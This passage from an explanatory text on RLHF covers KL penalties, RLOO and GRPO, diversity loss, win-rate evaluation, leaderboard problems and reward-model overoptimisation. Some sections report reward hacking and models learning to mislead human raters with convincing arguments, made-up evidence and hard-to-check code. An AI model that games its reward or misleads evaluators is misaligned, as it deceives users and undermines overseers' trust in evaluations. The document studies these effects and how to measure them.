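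A larger KL penalty would have been simpler, and Ouyang and colleagues tried one on their smallest model, using the pretrained GPT-3 as the anchor and raising β to 2, a hundred times the usual value. The reward fell sharply, and performance on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts. A policy can stay close to its anchor on requests for stories and emails while its translation gets worse, because nothing in training measures translation.

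### What the training costs

Reinforcement learning takes much more compute than supervised fine-tuning because the policy has to generate its own training data, one token at a time, and because PPO uses four models at once: the policy, the frozen supervised model, the reward model and the value function. In 2020, the reinforcement-learning stage for the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues took about 320 GPU-days. It covered a million summaries of at most 48 tokens, which works out to about 28 GPU-seconds per summary.

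Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and PPO-ptx took 60. (A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the two stages together added less than 2%. Ouyang and colleagues kept the value function as small as the reward model, which saved computation.

Most of the more recent published figures are for training on problems with checkable answers. The RLHF Book reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from November 2025, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours. These figures don't measure the compute used today for training on preference scores, which may be much less.

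### RLOO and GRPO

The value function takes up memory and needs training of its own. Simpler algorithms replace it by drawing several answers to each prompt and comparing them with each other. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) builds on REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992. As *Aligning to What?* (2025) sets it out, RLOO treats the whole answer as a single action and judges each of k answers against the average reward of the others:

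advantage of answer i = Rᵢ − average R of the other k − 1 answers

Suppose the supervised model answers the café prompt four times with A, A, B and C. The penalty is still zero, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 2. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. That average is 1 for each A, 0.67 for B and 0.33 for C, so the advantages are −1, 0.33 and 1.67. An update then makes A less likely, B a little more likely and C much more likely.

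GRPO, which usually subtracts the average of the whole group, gives 1.25, 0.25 and −0.75. These are exactly three quarters of the RLOO values, so up to this point the two algorithms differ only in step size. In its original form GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so a group of nearly equal scores moves the policy about as much as a group with large differences. That should help with the accurate but flat reward models that Razin and colleagues found to slow training, but it can also magnify differences that are only noise. The remaining differences are minor. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, while RLOO has none, as *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) notes. RLOO includes the KL penalty in the reward, and GRPO usually adds it to the loss.

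GRPO does not use a value function, but for open-ended requests it still needs a source of preference scores. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a method that needs no reward model, which is true only when a program can check the answers. Preference scores suit GRPO rather well because it compares answers within a group. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls GRPO especially convenient when rewards are comparable within a prompt, as they are when they come from a reward model fitted to comparisons. Subtracting the group's average removes each prompt's typical score level, which a value function would have to learn.

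The direct evidence on preference scores favours RLOO, but there is little of it, and much of it comes from small models. *Back to Basics* (2024) compared RLOO with PPO on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. With four answers per prompt, RLOO's win rates against the data sets' original answers were higher than PPO's by 10.3 points on summaries and by 14.5 and 32.1 points on dialogue, depending on the model. The judgements were simulated, not human. *MA-RLHF* (2024) also trained on Reddit summaries, starting RLOO and PPO from the same policy and reward model with 2 billion parameters, and found them about equally good. The gap between the algorithms varies from nothing to 32 points, probably as much because of how well each team tuned PPO as because of the algorithms themselves. Still, neither comparison gives a reason to train a value function.

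In *Back to Basics*, RLOO beat RAFT, which fine-tunes only on the best answer, in every setting when both used the same number of samples. The average win rates were 61.3% against 56.1% with two samples per prompt, and 61.9% against 59.5% with four. Low-scoring answers therefore seem useful for training on preference scores too, although RLOO's advantage was smaller with four samples.

Practitioners don't all agree on when to use PPO or GRPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends PPO when the reward is a nuanced reward-model score and quality matters most, arguing that PPO's value function can credit individual tokens. It recommends GRPO when answers are checkable or computing power is limited. The guide presents this as a rule of thumb and reports no experiment to support it. It also warns that GRPO may not reduce computation much, because it may generate eight times as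 many answers per prompt, which makes the total about the same.

Beam shows that GRPO can work on preference judgements in a large current model. Its reward came from a language model that compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The developers had tried scoring each answer separately, but the scores in every group fell within about a quarter of the available range. Using the judge's degree of preference gave almost the full reward for trivial improvements, and plain verdicts on pairs worked best. The final run improved throughout on held-out prompts, though an earlier one had collapsed when the policy exploited its reward model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes no PPO run for comparison, so it doesn't show whether GRPO or PPO is better.

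### Loss of diversity

The formula for π* already implies that answers become less varied when β is small. Two independent replies from the café's supervised model differ 62% of the time, compared with 60% under the best policy for β = 1 and 33% under the best policy for β = 0.5.

This happens even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when a population disagrees about two answers, RLHF greatly over-represents the majority. If 60% of raters prefer B to C, the fitted scores differ by log 1.5. A policy that starts with both equally likely ends up with odds of 1.5^(1/β) in favour of B. With β = 1 it gives B 60% of the time, matching the raters, but with β = 0.1 it gives B 98% of the time.

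Measurements agree with the theory. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) summarizes several studies in which reinforcement learning on preferences reduced variety in wording, sentence structure and ideas compared with supervised fine-tuning. In one, by Kirk and colleagues, answers became more alike both for a single prompt and across different prompts. This loss of variety matters most to people who need several distinct attempts, as in brainstorming or choosing the best of many answers. Nakano and colleagues suspected that it limited their results when they chose the best of 64.

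Reinforcement learning isn't always the main culprit, however. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion parameters, through each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. The changes are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity:

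| Olmo 3 model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think model lost most of its variety by imitating long reasoning from just two other models. The Instruct model's supervised data came from more sources, and it lost more at the preference stage. The reinforcement learning here used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so these figures can't show what RLHF would have done. But they show that a fair test of RLHF must compare the policy with its supervised starting point, because a comparison with the pretrained model would attribute earlier losses to RLHF.

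Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall remained on short programming problems and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints. For creative writing, the 16 stories for each prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones before post-training and 2.6 after, even though the wording became more varied. An automated judge still preferred the post-training stories in over 97% of comparisons, but it saw them only in pairs, so its preferences could not reflect how similar the whole set was.

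Developers can reward variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to the reward model's score, and reports outputs that vary more in wording and meaning than those from ordinary RLHF, at about the same quality.

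## Measuring quality gains with human raters

Reinforcement learning trains the model to raise the reward model's score, so a higher score is weak evidence of better answers. For independent evidence, developers measure the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the trained model's answer to a baseline's. But the win rate also depends on the prompts, the baseline and the judges.

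### Setting up the comparison

The 2022 InstructGPT evaluation is a good example to follow. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so no customer's requests appeared in both the training and test sets. A random split could have put versions of the same request in both. They chose the 175-billion-parameter supervised model as the fixed baseline because its quality was near the middle of the range. Against a very weak baseline, every decent model wins almost every time, so the results do not show which is better. Raters who had supplied no training data also judged the models, to check whether the models had learned only the training raters' preferences.

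Customers had written the prompts for early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team ran the comparison again with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results changed little, though the final models did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and the answers should appear in random order in case raters favour the first one they read. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, takes both precautions on a small voting site and sets a minimum reading time. The site's records are less reliable. Its counter shows 1,587 accepted votes, which should give 3,174 model appearances because each vote compares two models, but the totals for the 18 models add up to 2,914. Without the raw vote log, the researchers could only guess at the reason. Older votes also lack a record of the exact texts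 compared, so nobody can work out what voters disliked about those texts.

A preference alone gives little information about why a rater chose an answer, so the yes-or-no questions that InstructGPT's raters answered were useful for catching faults such as made-up facts or broken constraints. Ouyang and colleagues dropped an early question about whether an answer was potentially harmful, because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the answer. In the café example, a rater might prefer the flattering answer C and still tick a box for burying the main problem, a fault that a developer who saw only the preference would miss.

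### How many judgements are enough

Suppose a model wins a share p of n independent judgements. The standard error, a measure of how far that share typically falls from the true win rate, is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. InstructGPT's best-known result is a win rate of 85% over GPT-3, with a margin of 3 points. About 540 independent judgements would give that margin.

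Small improvements take more judgements to detect. With 780 judgements, a team needs an observed win rate of at least 53.5% to rule out an even match at the usual 5% significance level. If the true win rate is 55%, the team has about an 80% chance of observing a rate that high.

| True win rate | Judgements needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
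| 70% | 47 |

These numbers assume independent judgements, but raters who judge the same pair of answers partly repeat each other. If m raters judge each pair and their votes have a correlation of c, then n judgements are worth n / (1 + (m − 1)c) independent ones. InstructGPT's training raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which for evenly matched models implies a correlation of about 0.45. If three raters each judge the same 260 pairs, their 780 judgements are therefore worth about 410 independent ones, and it would be better to spend the money on new prompts. A similar problem arises when a few raters with unusual tastes supply most of the judgements.

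### Feedback against imitation on Reddit posts

The first strong evidence for the combined procedure came from a 2020 study of summarization by Stiennon and colleagues. Raters compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own. To keep differences in length small, the researchers used only posts whose original summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Raters preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, and 43% of the time for a supervised model ten times as large. The rate was higher still for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model.

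The feedback models had learned to write longer summaries, however. One common way to correct for length is to fit the judgements with an equation such as

log-odds of winning = a + b × log( length of answer / length of baseline's answer )

The second term is zero when the two answers are equally long, so σ(a) estimates the win rate at equal length. AlpacaEval uses the same idea to correct its win rates for length. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, controlling for length lowered the feedback models' win rates by about 5 points, leaving the larger one at about 65%. Length differences accounted for roughly a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

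It isn't clear that correcting for length should remove all of this third. A longer summary can include more of what matters, and the feedback models improved most on coverage. But their reward model also gave too much weight to length, so some of the extra words probably raised the reward without helping readers. The corrected and uncorrected figures are best read as a range.

Raters also scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four. The larger feedback model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of its size and 23% for the summaries the posters wrote. On news articles, it did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it wrote summaries about half as long. That makes it less likely that the model had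 only learned a trick that worked on Reddit posts.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

The comparison with GPT-3 covered a much wider range of requests. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time (plus or minus 4 points) when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples. The second figure is fairer because any user could have written such a prompt. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening text, and they used the reward model's scores to choose between the candidates. Raters preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 when GPT-3 had no such prompt.

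Both stages of training improved the ratings. Raters liked GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, then the supervised models, and they most liked the InstructGPT models, which were also trained with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with the supervised baseline. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. The FLAN and T0 models won 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the same baseline, which had learned from about 13,000 examples. The public collections consist largely of classification and question answering, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas.

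These results also allow a check on indirect comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 73.4% and 29.8% against a common baseline imply that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. In direct comparisons, it won 78% of the time (±4 points). The same calculation, applied to the 61% and 43% from the summarisation experiment, gives the small feedback model a 67% win rate over the large supervised one, which may also be too high.

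The checks for specific faults mostly agreed with the raters' preferences. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. The one exception was the smallest InstructGPT model. Raters preferred it to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, but it was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

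### A missing baseline

None of these results shows that comparisons are a better use of raters' time than demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, which took raters thousands of hours, while their supervised baseline imitated summaries that Reddit users had quickly written for their own posts. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't afford an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations for a supervised baseline. The feedback model's lead may therefore come partly from better human data. InstructGPT has a milder form of the same problem. Its contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts in addition to writing the demonstrations, and no supervised model was trained on the extra demonstrations they could have written with the same effort.

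Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, came closer to a fair test. They set budgets of 100 to 20,000 training examples and split each one between demonstrations and comparisons in different proportions. They did more than 1,000 training runs on summaries, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics, mainly with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, mixing some demonstrations with a larger share of comparisons worked best. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations worked as well as 20,000 examples with three quarters demonstrations.

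Training without demonstrations hurt results, especially in mathematics. The pretrained model often gave an answer without any reasoning, and comparisons alone didn't teach it to reason in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before training on comparisons raised results on such analytical tests by 15–20%. In mathematics, though, even the best mix of the two did only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

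For their main results, Raghavendra and colleagues assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. This is roughly right for human data, given the estimates they cite of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. When they varied the cost ratio, comparisons were still the better purchase after an initial set of demonstrations, unless demonstrations were much cheaper.

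Raghavendra and colleagues don't quite fill the gap that Stiennon and colleagues left. They trained directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries and the helpfulness of answers. They also used Reddit posters' own summaries as demonstrations for the summarisation task, so that part repeats the original weakness. The instruction-following results avoid this problem because both kinds of data came from language models and a program could check the constraints. These results make it fairly likely that comparisons are worth buying in quantity. A test with a reward model, human judges and paid writers would be better evidence on the original claim.

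### When raters approve wrong answers

A policy trained on human preferences could learn to persuade raters instead of helping them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this on two tasks with known answers. In one task, the model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The models had 7 billion parameters and went through supervised fine-tuning, then PPO.

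The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers about stories, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The judges saw 250 questions per task and had three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program. They could read the story or run their own tests on the program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after reinforcement learning, and no judge saw the same question twice.

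| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on similar questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

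The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Approval rose in every case, while correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the reward model trained on Arena votes. The judges weren't very reliable to begin with. An error rate of 41–43% is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and the 58.5% in the first row is worse than guessing.

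The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote a few more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. The later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a judge wrote, whereas wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first test. In the story task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments and made up more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

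Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious flaws in the setup. The stories were about 5,000 tokens long, but the program cut them to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no story at all. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check an argument, so it could only reward how the argument sounded. The supervised model supplied with the code chose the second answer 88.5% of the time, and each reward-trained version almost always gave the same answer letter.

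Chandna and colleagues then repeated the second experiment in the table with the full stories, a newer base model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy barely rose above chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains the lack of learning better than it explains the original decline. They didn't repeat the other story experiment or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the prompts were cut off, and they ran no new human evaluation.

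In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers defend the design, noting that shortened text is common in popular training software and that real raters also lack the time to check long documents. They still regard the result as an example of unintended deception. The point about raters is reasonable, but a developer who knew that the policy couldn't see the evidence would fix that before training. The human measurements remain useful because they show that approval can rise without any gain in correctness, even among paid judges with an incentive to be right. They are a poor guide to how often this happens in well-run RLHF, or how large the effect is.

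*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and true but misleading statements all became more common on a test of marketplace conversations. A win rate would have shown only the improvement in satisfaction. Developers can guard against this by including questions with known answers in an evaluation and reporting how often raters approve wrong answers.

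### Language models as judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to judge which answer is better. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0011 for each preference label from GPT-4o, compared with the $0.67 cited for a human label. At those prices, the 4,900 judgements needed to detect a 52% win rate would cost about $5 with GPT-4o and $3,300 with human raters.

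A bigger sample reduces only random error. If a judge favours long answers or its own style, thousands more verdicts make the estimated win rate more precise but leave it biased. The judge may also have the same biases as the reward model, especially if the reward model learned from labels by a similar language model. Training can then raise both the policy's reward and its win rate by exploiting those biases.

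*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares rankings by a model judge with Arena's ranking by human votes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For twelve choices of baseline, tau ranged from 0.43 to 0.54, so the judge and the voters put 71% to 77% of pairs of models in the same order. The same rankings agreed much better with one based on comparisons between all the models (0.91 to 0.96), so the choice of baseline probably isn't the main reason for the mismatch. Some of it may come from the judge and some from the biases of Arena's voters. A model judge is good enough to pick out large differences during development, but people still need to check the result when two strong models are similar in quality.

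### Public voting sites

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects votes from ordinary users, who don't learn the models' names until they have voted. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model rather than the Elo system, because Elo scores depend on the order in which the votes arrive.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized the site's rules. It examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Chance alone can produce a gain under such a rule. If 27 equally good versions are each compared 780 times with an equally good baseline, the highest-scoring one will win 53.6% of its comparisons on average, just enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

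Companies also received very unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable parameters shared 29.7%. Such data can help a developer tune a model to the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They attribute this gain mainly to overfitting to the site, though some of it may reflect better answers to real users' questions. The site had also quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, many more than the 47 it listed as retired, which makes scores less reliable because raters no longer compare older models with newer ones.

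Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and much of the evidence comes from public vote records that others can check. They recommend that Arena publish every score, limit private testing and show models to voters more evenly.

Even with fairer rules, the votes would measure the same thing. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarises research showing that people can manipulate such rankings, that a single score hides differences between tasks, and that voters reward answers that seem helpful, with little regard for whether they are correct. Visitors to a website have even less reason to check an answer than the paid judges in the story experiment.

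### Rising standards

Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. Voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of rejections rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

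The voters themselves became stricter. The same people rejected more answers over time, and newcomers in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Harder prompts could in principle explain part of the rise in rejections, and this can't be checked directly because the vote log doesn't contain the prompts' text. But the rise persisted on easy prompts, in each of the seven most common languages, and after correcting for task type. Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair won the same share of decisive votes each month.

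If raters have become stricter since last year, a developer who compares last year's average rating with this year's may wrongly conclude that a model has got worse, or may miss a real improvement. To avoid this, the developer can have the current raters judge the old model again alongside the new one, or keep a few unchanged models in every round as a reference. Chen and colleagues tested the second approach by using votes on other models to estimate how much standards changed each month. Correcting for that change reduced the average monthly rise in rejections from 1.40 points to 0.19.

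## Deciding how hard to optimise against the reward model

Developers can choose how strongly to favour high scores. In best-of-n sampling they set n, and in reinforcement learning they set the KL penalty and the length of training. In the café example, a fairly mild setting works best:

| n | Average reward-model score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
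| 4 | 1.53 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.51 |

The score rises with every increase in n, but true quality peaks at n = 4. Up to that point, selection mainly replaces answer A, the general tips, with something better. At n = 4, selection picks A only 6% of the time, so further draws mostly replace the blunt answer B with the flattering answer C.

A developer normally sees only the middle column. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used human raters to fill in the last one. They trained a series of summarisation policies on an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked raters to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. Mild optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, raters' approval fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually approval fell as the model's scores rose. When the team used best-of-n to maximise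 ROUGE, which measures word overlap, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models. It seems that a better measure can be optimised further before quality starts to fall.

### Replacing raters with a gold reward model

Mapping such curves in detail would take far more human judgements than most teams can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth for testing. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n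 and PPO, and tracked the gold score.

This design measures only how far a proxy departs from its judge, the gold model. It leaves out the judge's own mistakes, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. One such mistake appears in their example of a model asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was about tornadoes and had a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored that slightly higher than the sponge (0.55 against 0.48). Gold scores for a single question vary this erratically, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

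### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the average gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

A gain of 1 is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how quickly that rise slows. Both constants differ between the two methods and between proxies, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

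For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), so the peak lies at a divergence of α²/(4β²) and has a height of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or 4 nats, and the gain there is 1. The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n converts nats into numbers of answers:

| Answers per prompt | Divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
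| 6 | 1 nat | 0.75 |
| 19 | 2 nats | 0.91 |
| about 150 | 4 nats | 1.00 |
| 8,100 | 8 nats | 0.83 |
| 24 million | 16 nats | 0 |

The curve is flat near the top, so stopping early sacrifices little of the gain. With these constants, 19 answers give 91% of the largest possible gain, and 8,100 answers give a smaller gain than 19 do.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, and the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79. Its position is very sensitive to the constants. If β were 10% smaller, the peak would move from 20 nats to 35, whereas the same change in the best-of-n example would move it only from 4 nats to 4.9. An estimate of the peak from the early part of a reinforcement-learning run is therefore likely to have a large error. The formula also fails near d = 0, where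 its slope becomes infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats).

Reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, and also to overoptimise. A limit of 4 nats that suits best-of-n could therefore stop PPO long before it has made useful progress. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

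More recent measurements agree. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average score any policy could reach at each divergence. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

They also claim to have disproved the idea that the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Their exact result for the best policy under a KL penalty is

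gain in score = penalty × [ KL(π*, π_SFT) + KL(π_SFT, π*) ]

where the penalty is in points per nat. The café example with a penalty of 1 confirms it, since the two divergences are 0.32 and 0.33 nats and the average score rises by 0.65. But "disproved" seems too strong. If the supervised model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to σ√(2KL), which is the square-root rule again. The rule is best seen as an approximation that works when scores are roughly normal. The exact formula also describes the score that the policy is trained on, so it doesn't replace Gao and colleagues' curves for the gold score.

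### Selecting on noise

Choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers that are good and answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. For an answer whose score is some distance above average, Gao and colleagues show that

expected lead in quality = lead in score × Var(quality) / [ Var(quality) + Var(error) ]

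If true quality and the reward model's error each have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has a score about 2.5 points above average and a true quality about 1.25 points above average. A developer who trusted the score would expect twice the improvement that users got.

Such noise can't explain a decline, though. The real gain is always a fixed share of the apparent one, so more selection still helps, though more and more slowly. Because the gold score fell in their experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or the decline had another cause. They mainly suspect answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where readers benefit. They think noise lowers α and unfamiliar answers account for most of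 β.

A policy might also manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 series models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### What larger reward models and more data change

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and could be optimised against further before those scores fell. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked higher and after more optimisation.

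More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. In one check, the average loss after 2,000 comparisons was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times reduced the loss only to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. A small team therefore gains much more from new comparisons than from extra passes over old ones. The threshold may apply only to models of that time, or even only to that setup, since Gao and colleagues mention that it conflicted with other findings inside OpenAI.

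They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak support for this. If this is true, held-out loss would give an early hint of how far a team can optimise against a reward model, at least for reward models from the same family trained on the same kind of data.

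A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both scores peaked at almost the same divergence. A team could in principle find the peak with a small policy and apply the result to a large one, though a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding penalties of several strengths raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, as if they had stopped training earlier. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

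If it holds, a developer can learn as much from one long run with regularly saved versions as from several runs with different penalties. A penalty is still useful for a run that nobody is monitoring.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a theoretical reason why weak penalties are risky. Overrating an answer by one point multiplies its odds under the best policy by 2.7 when the penalty is 1, and by about 22,000 when it is 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore let a small rating error determine which answer the model gives, even if the same error would be harmless under a strong penalty.

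### How much optimisation a set of comparisons supports

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, for M comparisons and a divergence limit of K nats, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

The reasoning starts from a simplified model in which the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of m such draws is about σ√(2 log m) above average, so the data can't support a larger gain than that. Separately, a policy within K nats of the starting model can gain at most σ√(2K), however much it knows about the answers. The smaller of these limits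 applies:

gain ≤ σ√( 2 × min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose p is 0.01 and a team has 10,000 comparisons. The logarithm is then 5.3, so allowing the policy to drift beyond 5.3 nats can't raise the limit any further. Doubling the data would move that point to 6.0 nats and raise the largest possible gain by 6%. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy.

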